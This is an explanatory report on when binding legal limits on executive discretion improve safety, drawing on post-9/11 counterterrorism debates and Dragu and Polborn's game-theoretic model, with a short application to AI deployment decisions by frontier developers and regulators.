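# When do binding limits on executive discretion over dangerous activities raise safety?

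## Discretion and binding limits: the question and the two basic arguments

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States government had to guard against further attacks by al Qaeda. The law professor Eric Posner recalls in *Deference to the Executive* (2013) that officials did not know how many more of the group's members were in the country, what they planned or what resources they had. The public wanted protection, and many citizens were willing to give the executive more power at the expense of rights. The executive asked for freedom of action and took much of it, carrying out detentions, sweeps, ethnic profiling and new surveillance.

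Whether that freedom made anyone safer is a separate question from whether it was lawful or just. A legal limit on the executive may eventually forbid the one step that would have stopped an attack. The question is whether such a limit can still lower the overall danger, and under what conditions. Company leaders who decide when a powerful AI model is safe enough to release also ask for freedom to judge case by case, so the same question applies to them.

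### What makes a limit binding

Executive discretion is the freedom of an official or company leader to choose an action without a legal limit fixed beforehand. A binding limit is a known, enforceable rule that prohibits some actions and that the decision-maker cannot lift alone. For example, American police must normally bring anyone they arrest without a warrant before a judge within forty-eight hours. The simplest kind of binding limit is a cap, which sets a maximum level for an activity.

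Many apparent restraints don't meet this definition. The Bush administration gave its interrogators detailed protocols. One leaked memo specified the height from which they could pour water over a prisoner's face and how many seconds they could restrict breathing. The protocols bound the interrogators, but the executive branch had written them and could rewrite them. The executive can also disregard its own lawyers' advice. Posner notes that in 2011 the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the president on the law, told President Obama that keeping forces engaged in Libya would violate the War Powers Act. Obama relied on other advisers and went ahead.

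Enforcement can fail too, even when a limit is backed by criminal penalties. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required a judge's approval for national-security wiretaps and made wiretapping without it a crime. *The Poverty of Posner's Pragmatism* (Cole 2007) recounts that President Bush nevertheless authorized the National Security Agency to bypass the judges. A federal court declared the program unconstitutional in 2006, and the administration announced its end in January 2007. By then, the president had not complied with the statute for about five years.

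Oversight after the fact, by a court or a legislative committee, leaves the choice open at the time of the decision. Liability also leaves it open, but the decision-maker may have to pay damages later, if a victim can prove the harm and there is still money to collect. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company can change without breaking the law. Any of these may change conduct, and a penalty that is large and certain enough comes close to a prohibition. Brookings (2016) places the devices politicians use to commit themselves to a policy on a similar scale, from institutions such as central banks, through clear targets, to formal public advice. It also warns that a government can bind itself too tightly to one goal.

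### The case for discretion

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) contains the classic argument for discretion. Locke defined prerogative as "the power of doing public good without a rule", and he allowed that a ruler might at times have to break the law to do it. He argued that legislatures are large and slow and do not always sit, that nobody can foresee every accident, and that rules applied rigidly will sometimes do harm. In his example, it may be right to pull down an innocent man's house to keep a fire from spreading, even if property law forbids it.

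Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and Eric Posner's father, applied this way of thinking to terrorism within weeks of the September 11 attacks. In *Security Versus Civil Liberties* (2001), he describes a public-safety interest and a liberty interest, neither of which has priority. He argues that liberty should yield more as the threat grows, as long as the gain in security outweighs the loss of liberty. To the objection that officials habitually exaggerate danger, he replies that they have more often underestimated it, and he lists Pearl Harbor, the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Tet Offensive and September 11 itself. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only surprises, and a threat that officials overrated would not have produced one. In *War Fever*, Geoffrey Stone instead reads American wartime history as a long record of overreaction.

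In a later book, which Cole reviews, Richard Posner calls constitutional law "a loose garment" and argues that judges, who have no special knowledge of national security, should leave most such choices to the other branches. But he allows that a statute or a treaty may forbid what the Constitution permits. He objects to hard-to-undo limits that judges find in the Constitution, so his argument does not apply to every binding limit.

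In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that executives should have wide latitude in emergencies and that judges should not second-guess security policy. According to their critic Aziz Huq, in the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, they reason that executives make mistakes no more often in a crisis than at other times, while courts are more likely to strike the wrong balance in a crisis. In *The Credible Executive* (2007), Posner and Vermeule add that constraints are "all cost and no benefit" if the leader is a faithful agent, meaning someone who uses power for the public good as voters understand it.

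Posner and Vermeule argue that voters cannot tell a well-meaning leader from a bad one who makes the same speeches, so voters may withhold powers they would gladly grant to a well-meaning leader. Their remedy is for the well-meaning leader to signal good intentions by accepting restraints that a bad leader would find too burdensome. For example, Franklin Roosevelt brought the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox into his wartime cabinet, where they could see inside information and raise the alarm if policy went astray. So even these defenders of discretion see a use for restraint, but they value it as a signal that the leader chooses whether to send.

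Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rely mostly on politics to prevent real abuse. According to a review in Law & Liberty, their later book *The Executive Unbound* argues that public opinion, of which elections are an important part, blocks at least the worst abuses. In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, Posner has since rejected the popular reading that presidents face no legal constraint at all, but he predicts that any new statutes to rein in the presidency would erode as those of the 1970s did.

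In *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, a summary of their 2014 article, the political scientist Tiberiu Dragu and the economist Mattias Polborn set out the electoral argument for executive discretion, though they dispute its conclusion. Suppose the executive cares about security and about staying in office, and voters are more likely to re-elect a government that prevents attacks. More freedom of action should then increase security, because a policy that backfires loses votes. The strength of this pressure, called the electoral incentive, is the difference between an incumbent's chance of re-election without an attack and with one, multiplied by the value of holding office.

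Much depends on observability, meaning how far voters, investors, rivals or regulators can see an action or a risk before harm occurs. Secrecy creates a tension within the case for discretion. Eric Posner defends secrecy by arguing that a public policy that looks sensible may be redundant or harmful given another, secret policy. If he is right, voters cannot judge the public policy either. They can see whether an attack happened, but that is a much cruder basis for rewarding or punishing the executive.

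### Limits for the sake of liberty

The older reply is that unchecked power threatens the people it is supposed to protect. Locke himself wrote that when weak princes used prerogative for private ends, the people had to define it by express laws. He thought good princes were dangerous too, because their successors would cite their actions as precedents.

In Cole's modern version of the argument, a constitution is a precommitment, a promise that a society makes in calm times because it knows how it will behave when it is afraid. Ordinary politics is bad at correcting overreaction, because the majority is weighing its own safety against the liberty of an unpopular minority. During the Second World War, the government interned 120,000 people of Japanese descent and convicted none of them of sabotage. In the two years after September 11, it put more than 5,000 foreign nationals in preventive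 detention, and by Cole's count in 2007 it had convicted none of them of a terrorist crime. These figures are strong evidence of how much fear harms innocent people, but weaker evidence about security, because a detention that foiled a plot might also have ended without a conviction.

Cole's argument does not depend on whether the limits improve security. He grants that trials without juries, searches without warrants and even torture might hinder terrorists, though he believes many such shortcuts backfire. He holds that the Constitution was meant to forbid these methods even if they work. A reader who cares only about preventing the next attack could accept all of this and still want the limits removed.

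### Limits for the sake of security

Another line of argument addresses that reader directly. An early example is The Responsive Community's *Truth about Our Institutions* (2002), a reply to Richard Posner that stresses the deadly errors of unchecked governments. Stephen Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009) develops the argument at length, starting with the example of a hospital room.

In the emergency room, urgency is the main argument for rules, although it is usually an argument for discretion. People under pressure freeze, or fixate on one danger and miss another, and a rehearsed rule catches mistakes they would otherwise let through. Holmes describes two nurses who hurried in to give his daughter a transfusion while she lay in a coma. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from the chart, then they swapped and read both again, even though this took precious seconds.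 Holmes also cites a report that bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units fell by two thirds within three months of the introduction of a five-step checklist.

Holmes then separates urgency from novelty. A new threat doesn't always require a decision in seconds, and the threat of nuclear terrorism, which may last for decades, leaves time to think. For sudden and familiar dangers, he recommends first-order rules, which tell people what to do, such as wash their hands. For new and lasting dangers, he prefers second-order rules, which govern how people decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. A government may not be able to say in advance whom it will need to detain, but it can still set the procedure for deciding.

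He also argues that most hard choices in counterterrorism trade one kind of security for another, so the image of liberty and security on opposite sides of a scale is misleading. For example, if the CIA sends most of its Arabic speakers to Iraq, it takes them away from other work. Police who arrest a group early may lose intelligence, but if they wait, the plot may go ahead.

Eric Posner replied to Holmes that protocols suit emergencies that resemble earlier ones, which September 11 did not. Nurses would have to abandon even hand-washing if the tap water were tainted. He also argued that terrorists, unlike hospital patients, have a reason to study the government's rules in order to defeat them. Finally, he added that nurses are agents who follow rules somebody else wrote, so the example does not show that the people who write the rules should be bound too.

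That last reply is the strongest. The argument from novelty is weaker against second-order rules, because a government can require a judge to review every detention without knowing who its next enemy will be. On secrecy, the two men are partly talking about different rules. Publishing a surveillance method helps the people under surveillance, but publishing a ban on torture reveals much less.

Holmes and Posner are both arguing about error. Holmes's case for limits assumes an executive who panics or gets fixated, and Posner doubts that outsiders would do better. Holmes touches on another argument for limits in a footnote about the rules that keep unlawfully obtained evidence out of court. Such rules discourage police from intruding on innocent households, and so protect a community's long-run willingness to share information with them. A community that reports plots is a cooperating party,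 meaning someone other than the decision-maker whose own effort also affects safety. Dragu and Polborn claim that legal limits can raise security even when the executive is rational, wants to prevent attacks and answers to voters who punish failure.

### Games, commitments and externalities

An old story about kings contains most of the economic ideas needed to assess a claim like that. A king at war gains by seizing his subjects' property. His subjects know this, so they invest little, and the king ends up with a poor country to tax. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* uses the story to introduce Douglass North and Barry Weingast's well-known argument that England became strong enough to win wars against France by constraining its Crown.

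The king and his subjects are in a game, where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Seizure with low investment is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Both might prefer that the king hold back and the subjects invest, but a promise from the king would not bring this about, because he would gain by seizing once they had invested. This is a commitment problem, in which someone would gain from promising restraint but cannot keep to it, because they would gain by deviating once others have formed their expectations.

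A king who cares only about saving the realm may still seize property when the war goes badly, and his subjects will expect it. The claim that limits on a faithful agent have only disadvantages does not account for this. For the same reason, the subjects must know about a binding limit, because a secret one would not change what they expect.

An externality, by contrast, is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who had no part in the choice. Holmes mentions the loosely regulated trade in missiles and in circuits for roadside bombs, where buyer and seller both profit and others bear the danger. A rule can help there by stopping the sale, without changing anyone's trust or expectations.

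### Preventing a crisis and responding to one

In Locke's example, someone pulls down a house to stop a fire that is already burning. Locke's prerogative lets the executive act until the legislature can meet, and its justification ends when the fire is out. But a government that must prevent attacks needs its powers every day, including the many days when nothing happens, so Dragu and Polborn describe crisis prevention as a seemingly permanent claim to discretion.

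The longer an executive claims discretion, the harder it is to justify by the need for speed, since a legislature has time to debate a policy that will run for years. Eric Posner objects that the line between an emergency and longer-term policy is hard to draw in practice. After September 11 the danger continued, and officials had to write new rules while expecting another attack. He concedes, however, that if al Qaeda struck again ten years later, the argument for deference would be weaker because the government would know more. This implies that the case for discretion weakens as the government becomes familiar with a threat.

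### Two questions about AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Deployment means putting a model into use, either by releasing it to the public or by running it internally. One question is whether a binding limit on the developer's deployment decisions would raise safety. A company leader makes these decisions while answering to investors and customers and watching competitors. The leader is subject to a mixture of voluntary commitments and laws that are still new.

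The other question is whether limits on the government's discretion would raise or lower safety. Suppose a statute lets an agency block any release it judges dangerous. The statute moves discretion from the company to officials, so everything that Locke, Cole and Holmes say about officials applies to the agency. An argument that settles one of the two questions may leave the other open.

A formal model can prove that a binding limit raises safety under stated assumptions, which refutes the claim that limits can never do so, but it cannot establish whether those assumptions hold in a given country or industry. Field data on police, soldiers and emergency powers come from decisions with real stakes. But governments do not adopt limits at random, so a safer country with stricter rules may have been safer to begin with. Experiments can isolate a limit's effect by assigning it at random, though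 usually the stakes are smaller and the participants are not presidents or chief executives. The record of AI companies is the most direct evidence about AI, but it is short. Researchers can learn whether a company kept a promise or obeyed a rule much sooner than they can learn whether doing so prevented a disaster.

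## Theory: how a legal limit can make counterterrorism more effective

Dragu and Polborn (2009), in *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability*, an early working-paper version of their 2014 article, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A government chooses between normal and excessive surveillance of a minority community. The community chooses between low and high cooperation, for instance by passing on or keeping quiet about suspicious activity. The government, the community and the voters all want to prevent an attack. Its probability depends on both choices:

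| | Low cooperation | High cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal surveillance | 10% | 5% |
| Excessive surveillance | 8% | 3% |

Excessive surveillance lowers the probability of an attack by two percentage points and high cooperation lowers it by five, regardless of what the other side does. Preventing an attack is worth 100 units to everyone. The government loses 3 units if it uses excessive surveillance. The community loses nothing from high cooperation under normal surveillance, but it loses 10 units under excessive surveillance, which antagonizes the people whose help the government needs.

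Suppose first that voters will re-elect the government even if an attack occurs. Excessive surveillance then gains the government 2 units (two percent of 100) but loses it 3, so the government keeps surveillance normal. The community cooperates, and the probability of an attack is 5%.

Now suppose voters will re-elect the government only if there is no attack, and re-election is worth 200 units. The government now has 300 units at stake, so reducing the probability of an attack by two percentage points is worth 6 units to it, and it switches to excessive surveillance. The community would now lose 10 units and gain 5 from high cooperation, so it cooperates less. The probability of an attack rises to 8%, even though the prospect of re-election gives the government a stronger reason to prevent one.

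The government ends up with an expected payoff of 273. Its payoff would be 285 with normal surveillance and a cooperative community, but it can't achieve this by promising restraint, because if the community believed the promise and cooperated, the government could raise its payoff to 288 by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, and a law that prohibited excessive surveillance would solve it.

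### The general model

In their 2014 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Dragu and Polborn model an executive and a community that can each choose any level of effort against terrorism. The executive chooses s, the level of repressive counterterrorism, which includes drone strikes, ethnic profiling, coercive interrogation and surveillance of particular communities. The community chooses i, its own effort, such as reporting plots, arguing against extremism or refusing to support terrorists. The probability of an attack, p(s, i), falls as either s or i rises, with diminishing returns. In the basic version, the effect of each side's effort does not depend on the other side's level of effort.

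Both sides choose at the same time. In practice one may act first, but the government keeps many of its operations secret, so the community has to decide how much to help without knowing what the government is doing.

The voter then sees only whether an attack occurred. An attack lowers the incumbent's chance of re-election by an amount Q. Voters can have good reason to respond this way. In an appendix, Dragu and Polborn suppose that politicians differ in their ability to prevent attacks and that nobody, including the politicians, knows who is good at it. An attack is then evidence of low ability, so even a voter who cares only about the future becomes less willing to keep the incumbent.

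In slightly simplified notation, the executive's payoff is:

Executive's payoff = constant − p(s, i) × M − C(s)

C(s) is the cost of repression, which rises more and more steeply as s grows. M, the executive's total stake in preventing an attack, equals G + QR, where G is the executive's own concern for security, R is the value of holding office, and QR is the electoral incentive.

The community's payoff is:

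Community's payoff = U(s) − p(s, i) × D(s) − K(i)

U(s) is the community's well-being if there is no attack, K(i) is the cost of helping, and D(s) is the community's stake in preventing an attack. The results depend heavily on the assumption that D(s) falls as s rises. The community always prefers no attack, but harsh treatment makes it care less about preventing one. The results are identical if harsh treatment instead raises the cost of helping. Field data are needed to show whether real communities react in either way.

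Each side increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. For the executive, this gives the first-order condition:

(1) −∂p/∂s × M = C′(s)

The expression ∂p/∂s is the change in the probability of an attack for a small increase in s, with i held fixed. It is negative, so the left side is the benefit of slightly more repression. The right side is the extra cost. The community's condition has the same form:

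(2) −∂p/∂i × D(s) = K′(i)

The executive knows that repression harms cooperation, but equation (1) contains no term for this harm because the community cannot see s and responds only to the level it expects. If the executive secretly held back, it would lose some security without gaining any cooperation. It therefore takes i as given and chooses the level that satisfies equation (1), which the article calls s*. The community can work this out, so it expects s* and helps accordingly.

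Dragu and Polborn prove (Proposition 1) that this game has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which neither side randomizes. Because there is only one such equilibrium, we can ask how it changes when voters become more demanding.

### When electoral pressure backfires

Suppose that voters start to care more about terrorism, so that Q rises. M rises with it, and by equation (1) the executive chooses more repression. The community expects this, its stake in preventing an attack shrinks, and by equation (2) it helps less. The overall effect is:

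Change in p = (∂p/∂s + ∂p/∂i × di/ds) × change in s

The first term in the parentheses is the direct effect of repression, which makes an attack less likely. The second term is the effect of losing some of the community's help, which makes an attack more likely. By Proposition 2, stronger electoral incentives raise the probability of an attack if and only if the loss of help outweighs the direct effect:

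|∂p/∂i| × |di/ds| > |∂p/∂s|

The vertical bars mean that only sizes count. The community's responsiveness, |di/ds|, follows from equation (2):

|di/ds| = |∂p/∂i| × |D′(s)| ÷ (∂²p/∂i² × D(s) + K″(i))

So electoral pressure is more likely to backfire when repression does little to stop attacks directly and the community's help does a lot. The same is true when repression quickly erodes the community's stake, or when the community can easily adjust its effort (a small denominator). When the inequality fails, electoral pressure makes people safer, as the defenders of discretion expect. An incumbent who is almost sure to win or lose will respond less than one in a close race, but this changes only the size of the effect, not its direction.

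### What a cap improves

Suppose the law caps repression somewhat below s*. However much the community helps, the executive wants to get as close to s* as it can, so it represses up to the cap. The community knows the cap, expects that level of repression, and helps more than it would without the cap.

By Proposition 3, a range of caps just below s* leaves the executive itself better off. At s*, the gains and losses from a little more repression are equal, so the executive loses almost nothing from slightly less repression, and it gains more from the additional cooperation. The executive may therefore be glad that the cap exists, even though it would exceed the cap if it could.

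The same range of caps also increases the net benefit of prevention, which is the executive's payoff without the part that comes from re-election (Proposition 4). This net benefit equals a constant minus the sum of p × G and C(s). If the cap lowers the probability of an attack, risk and cost both fall, so the net benefit rises. If the cap raises that probability, Proposition 3 implies that the savings on repression outweigh the added risk at the executive's full stake M, so they also outweigh it at the smaller stake G.

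In the second case, the cap raises the net benefit but makes attacks more likely. Dragu and Polborn write that a limited executive "achieves the objective of terrorism prevention more effectively", but this claim is about benefits minus costs. A mild cap has the opposite effect on attacks to the one in Proposition 2. A cap just below s* makes an attack less likely only if the loss of help from slightly more repression would have outweighed the direct effect.

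Both propositions hold without elections. If R were zero, the executive would still take the community's help as given, choose more repression than is in its own interest, and benefit from a mild cap. This contradicts Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's view that constraining a faithful agent brings no benefit. Even a perfectly public-spirited leader has this commitment problem, and re-election concerns make it worse.

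According to Proposition 5, stronger electoral incentives never raise the probability of an attack when there is a cap, provided that someone resets the cap optimally as demand changes. In the proof, the optimal cap is the one that maximizes the executive's own payoff, given how the community responds.

The proof is short. Let the executive's stake be M₁ when voters are less demanding and M₂ when they are more demanding. Let the best caps be s₁ and s₂, and the resulting probabilities p₁ and p₂. Since each cap is the best one for its own stake:

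−p₁M₁ − C(s₁) ≥ −p₂M₁ − C(s₂)

−p₂M₂ − C(s₂) ≥ −p₁M₂ − C(s₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves (p₁ − p₂)(M₂ − M₁) ≥ 0. Because M₂ is larger than M₁, p₂ cannot exceed p₁.

If the cap stays fixed below s*, greater demand changes neither side's effort, so the probability of an attack stays the same. A fixed cap therefore prevents electoral pressure from making an attack more likely, but it also prevents that pressure from making an attack less likely in cases where it otherwise would.

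Proposition 5 does not compare capped and uncapped executives. In their later summary for the AJPS website, Dragu and Polborn wrote that security "always increases" if there are explicit legal limits. The propositions do not support a claim that broad.

The executive's preferred cap is also generally stricter than the cap that would minimize attacks. Because repression is costly to the executive, it prefers to stop while a little more would still make an attack slightly less likely. In an example with particular formulas in Dragu and Polborn's working paper, the outcome depends on a ratio that compares the executive's stake relative to its costs with the community's stake relative to its costs. When the ratio is above 1, electoral pressure backfires. But the executive's preferred cap produces fewer attacks than discretion only when the ratio is above about 1.72. Between 1 and 1.72, a mild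 cap would reduce attacks, but the executive's preferred cap would increase them.

### A numerical example

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic rather than realism. Let p = 0.8 − 0.2s − 0.6i. Each side's effort reduces its payoff by half the square of the effort, s²/2 or i²/2. The community's stake is 1 − ks, where k is the rate at which repression reduces it. The executive's stake is M. Effort lowers p at a constant rate, but each side still has a single best choice because each added unit of effort reduces its payoff by more than the last.

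Equation (1) becomes s = 0.2M, and equation (2) becomes i = 0.6(1 − ks). Putting the second into the formula for p gives:

p = 0.44 + (0.36k − 0.2)s

Repression therefore makes an attack more likely, once the community has responded, if k is greater than about 0.56.

| k | M | Limit on s | s | i | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 3 | None | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.536 |
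| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.472 |
| 0.4 | 2 | None | 0.4 | 0.504 | 0.418 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.552 | 0.429 |

In the first three rows, repression seriously damages cooperation. Raising the executive's stake from 2 to 3 makes an attack more likely, and a cap of 0.2 makes an attack less likely than it is under discretion at either stake.

In the last two rows, the same cap does less damage. It makes an attack slightly more likely, because the extra help doesn't make up for the lost repression. Yet the executive's payoff, leaving out the constant, improves from −0.915 to −0.878. If half of the executive's stake comes from concern for security and half from re-election, the net benefit of prevention also improves, from −0.498 to −0.449. Both improve because of the savings on repression. Anyone who cares only about preventing the next attack should oppose this cap, though it might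 appeal to someone who also counts the money spent on repression and the harm it does to people.

The milder case also shows that Proposition 5 implies little about the level of security. With k = 0.4, the executive's favorite cap is 0.112 when M is 2 and 0.168 when M is 3. Consistent with the proposition, the probability of an attack falls from 0.434 to 0.431 as voters become more demanding. Without a cap, the probability would be lower in both cases, falling from 0.418 to 0.406.

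### Changing the model's details

In online supporting material, Dragu and Polborn report that their results hold in four extensions of the model. In the first, each side's effort may strengthen or weaken the effect of the other's. The second adds a terrorist organization that makes its own strategic choices. In the third, the community gets an imperfect signal of what the executive has done before it decides how much to help. In the fourth, everyone observes the legal limit with the same error.

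The working paper is more explicit about the case where the two kinds of effort reinforce each other. If government activity makes the community's help so much more useful that the community helps more, then stronger electoral incentives always make an attack less likely. The government would then want to commit to doing more than it would otherwise choose. Witness protection might be an example, if people are more willing to come forward when they expect the police to guard them. The useful legal rule would then set a minimum level of protection instead of a cap.

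The extension with a strategic terrorist organization partly answers Eric Posner's objection that terrorists study the rules to defeat them. Dragu and Polborn suggest in the working paper that terrorists might attack only if the value of a success, multiplied by its probability, exceeds what they could gain by doing something else. Their choices then depend on how much the government and the community are doing. But terrorists could also learn from a published limit which methods they no longer need to fear. A model in which a limit matters only through the levels of s and i omits this effect.

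The working paper also applies the idea to an occupied country, where some of the population may sympathize with the insurgents. There, i can represent the absence of active support for the insurgents. An army that fights more aggressively kills more civilians by mistake and may drive others to join the insurgency.

### How much depends on secrecy

If the community could see exactly what the executive had done before deciding how much to help, the executive would have to take the reaction into account. Equation (1) would become:

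−(∂p/∂s + ∂p/∂i × di/ds) × M = C′(s)

If the community could observe the executive's conduct, the executive would hold back without any law. Dragu and Polborn prove in the working paper that the community would then cooperate more, and that stronger electoral incentives would never make an attack more likely. The argument for a legal limit therefore depends on how well the community can observe this conduct.

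They argue that anything short of perfect observation gives the same result as no observation at all. They rely on *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995), which studies games in which one player moves first. Moving first can be an advantage if the other player sees the move and has to adapt to it. Bagwell found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage.

Suppose that in equilibrium the executive chooses a restrained policy with certainty. The community knows this, so if it receives a signal that looks like aggression, it concludes that the signal is wrong and helps just as much. But then the executive could be aggressive without losing any help, so restraint is not an equilibrium. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is the one that would arise if the community saw nothing.

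*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games a small cost of observing the first mover has the same effect, even without noise. Someone who is already sure what the first mover did has no reason to bear that cost.

The result depends on players never randomizing. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomize, and that its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. In this equilibrium the second player can't be certain what the first has done, so the second player has a reason to use the signal. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the finding to games with more players. Except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one outcome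 of the game with perfect observation can still be approximately reached in equilibrium when there is a little noise.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute with 120 economics students in Berlin. In each pair, a leader chose between two actions, and a follower then responded to a signal of that choice. A leader who committed to one action earned 4.80 if the follower adapted to it, but would have earned 6.40 by secretly switching to the other action while the follower still adapted to the first. The leader faced the same temptation as an executive who has promised restraint. The signal was always right in one group, wrong 1% of the time in another, and wrong 10% of the time in a third. Each group had 20 leaders and played five rounds, with a new partner every time.

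More leaders with noisy signals chose the committed action in the fifth round than in the first, contrary to Bagwell's prediction that they would give up on commitment. With 1% noise, the number rose from 13 of 20 to 19, and with 10% noise it rose from 7 of 20 to 14. With a perfect signal, it went from 15 to 14, and Huck and Müller suspect that some of these students switched out of boredom. The published paper, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game instead of three and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

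This is good evidence that commitment can survive some imperfection, but much weaker evidence that a government could win trust through restraint in a secret program. The students' signals were right at least 90% of the time, and at the end of each round the followers learned what the leaders had done. A community under covert surveillance gets far worse information, and may get none for many years.

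A legal limit also contributes more when it covers tactics the community cannot see, such as covert surveillance and secret interrogations, because a government cannot show restraint just by stopping them. The working paper mentions a visible tactic, mass identity checks by German police outside major mosques. A government can show restraint by ending such checks, so a law adds mainly a promise that they will not return. Secrecy also makes limits on covert tactics harder to enforce, but judges with access to classified files can see much that the community cannot. Dragu and Polborn argue that a court can deter excesses without perfect information, as long as it is close to the truth often enough.

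### Whether reputation can replace law

Governments and communities deal with each other repeatedly, so an executive might keep a promise of restraint even without a law, because breaking it would ruin future cooperation. Game theorists have shown, in results called folk theorems, that repeated play can sustain cooperation in this way if the players care enough about the future.

Dragu and Polborn give two reasons why this may not work in counterterrorism. Elected officials may soon be out of office, so they care much more about winning the next election than about later problems, which a successor may have to face. And because operations stay secret for a long time, the community can't punish a broken promise until long after the executive has benefited from it.

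The example above shows roughly how impatient the executive would have to be to break its promise. Suppose k is 1, M is 2, and the executive has promised to keep s at 0.2. Keeping the promise gives a payoff of −0.964 in each period. Secretly raising s to 0.4, while the community helps as if the promise held, gives −0.944, a gain of 0.020 per period. When the community finds out, it stops trusting the executive for good and the payoff drops to −1.088, which is 0.124 worse than keeping the promise.

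If the executive values each period half as much as the one before, it is better off keeping the promise as long as the community would discover a breach within two periods. If it values each period 80% as much as the one before, it is better off keeping the promise even if discovery takes eight periods. Reputation is quite powerful here because the gain from cheating is small and the loss of help is large and lasting. Its effect would be weaker if the community forgave sooner or never learned the truth.

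The two replies give reasons to doubt that reputation will work, but they don't show that it must fail. They are most convincing for a leader near the end of a term who is running a program that will stay classified for decades. They are less convincing for a police department whose officers will work in the same neighborhood for years and whose conduct residents can see. Where reputation works, a legal limit has less of a commitment problem to solve.

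### A limit that people know and officials obey

In the model, the executive can't exceed the cap, but President Bush's warrantless wiretapping shows that even a criminal statute does not guarantee this. Dragu and Polborn point out in the working paper that a law provides no commitment if officials can count on a presidential pardon for breaking it. This holds even if they broke the law only to prevent an attack, since the community's expectations depend on what officials will do, not their motives. This is an unusual argument for prosecuting officials who order illegal torture. Letting them go unpunished would undermine the commitment, and with it the community's help, even if torture sometimes produced information that stopped an attack.

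Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that a ruler who wants to break the law may still obey it because rulers need soldiers, police and other administrators to carry out their orders. Administrators who carry out illegal orders may face prosecution or lose their careers after the ruler leaves power, so they put less effort into those orders. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy, which administrators will work harder to carry out.

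A legal limit can make counterterrorism more effective only if it is not too far below what the ruler wants. The effect also depends on what administrators expect of each other. If they expect their colleagues to work hard on illegal orders, they think the ruler will probably stay in power and protect them, so they work hard too. If they expect their colleagues to hold back, they think the ruler is more likely to fall, so they become more cautious.

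In a numerical example, administrators put an effort of 2 into legal orders. Their effort on illegal orders can be stable at either about 1.88 or about 0.59. The ruler's ideal policy is 3 on a scale where higher numbers are more repressive. If administrators settle on high effort, the ruler obeys a limit only if it is about 2.88 or above. If they settle on low effort, the ruler obeys any limit of about 1.59 or above. The threat of punishment is the same in both cases, and only the administrators' expectations of each other differ. Dragu and Polborn suggest that widely known human rights laws can shift these expectations toward low effort. So publicity may help a limit work by letting the community know what to expect of officials and letting officials know what to expect of each other.

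Officials may also tolerate small violations and resist large ones. In another version of the example, the legal limit is 1.8 and administrators work hard on illegal orders up to 2 but not beyond. The ruler chooses 2, which gives a payoff of 0.876, compared with 0.8 for obeying the law and 0.592 for choosing 3. This breaks the law slightly, but the policy stays well below the 3 that the ruler wanted. A community that understands this will base its cooperation on 2, the level it expects, rather than the statutory 1.8.

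Mild caps are therefore easier to enforce than drastic ones. This fits Proposition 3, under which only caps in some range below s* are guaranteed to make the executive better off. It fits less well with the optimal caps of Proposition 5. When k is 1 in the earlier numerical example, the executive's best cap is zero, a complete ban on repressive methods, which is also the cap an executive would have the most reason to break.

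The model's cap may also be broader than an actual statute. It limits s, which combines all repressive activity, while a real law might ban coercive interrogation without restricting drone strikes or mass surveillance. An executive under pressure from voters could then comply with the ban and use other repressive methods more. The community would have little reason to help more unless it cared especially about the banned method or the law also covered the likely substitutes.

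### Who sets the limit

The optimal cap in Proposition 5 serves the executive's interests, but only if someone else controls it when the time comes to act. Once the community has decided how much to help, an executive who controlled the cap would gain by raising it to s*. The community would foresee this, so the cap would achieve nothing. Dragu and Polborn acknowledge that executives have a reason to erode even the limits that benefit them. They look to James Madison's idea of separate branches of government that check one another, and leave how to maintain the limits to further research.

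A legislature could set the cap in advance, but nothing ensures it would pick the level Proposition 5 requires. Legislators answer to frightened voters too. If they respond to an attack by lifting the cap altogether, the outcome is the same as under discretion. If they never revise it, the cap can't adjust to a greater threat. *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention* (Dragu 2017) examines a different danger in loosening the rules after each attack. It models a security agency and a terrorist organization over time to study how a policy of restricting free speech and other rights after attacks affects the likelihood of terrorism in the first place. The 2014 model can't be used to study this effect, because neither the executive nor the terrorists in it anticipate that an attack will change the law.

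The working paper also considers ways to restrain the executive without capping its actions. One is a term limit. A leader who cannot run again has no electoral incentive, so M falls to G and repression falls too. But an attack becomes less likely only if Proposition 2's condition holds, and the leader still cannot commit to restraint. Another way is for voters to choose a leader who dislikes repression more than they do, much as a government might appoint a central banker who is tougher on inflation than the public. The community would know that such a leader would hold back even without a legal limit.

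*The partisan politics of counterterrorism* (Di Lonardo 2019) gives a reason to doubt that voters could rely on this. In his model, left-wing incumbents respond to terrorist threats more aggressively than right-wing ones because they need to convince voters they can be trusted to fight terrorism. A leader with a reputation for protecting civil liberties might be under the same pressure. Dragu and Polborn accept that voters may reward toughness for its own sake, and note that such rewards would push repression further above s* and strengthen the case for a limit.

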